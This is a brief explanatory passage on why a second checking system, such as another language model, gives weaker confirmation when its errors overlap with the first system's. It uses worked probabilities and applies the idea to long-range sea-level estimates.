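A second system can help check the first if it makes different errors. Suppose two systems each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of questions, and only 1.2% of the shared answers are wrong. If half of the questions each system gets wrong are ones the other also gets wrong, they agree on 90% of questions, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because 5.6% of the shared answers are wrong.

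Models from different developers can still make the same errors. Kwon cites a study in which models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the check used independent sources. A physical model of the estuary would probably be a better check on a language model than another language model. But measuring how many errors two systems share requires cases with known outcomes in which at least one of them was wrong. There are no such cases for sea level in 2120, and both systems would also rely on many of the same sea records.
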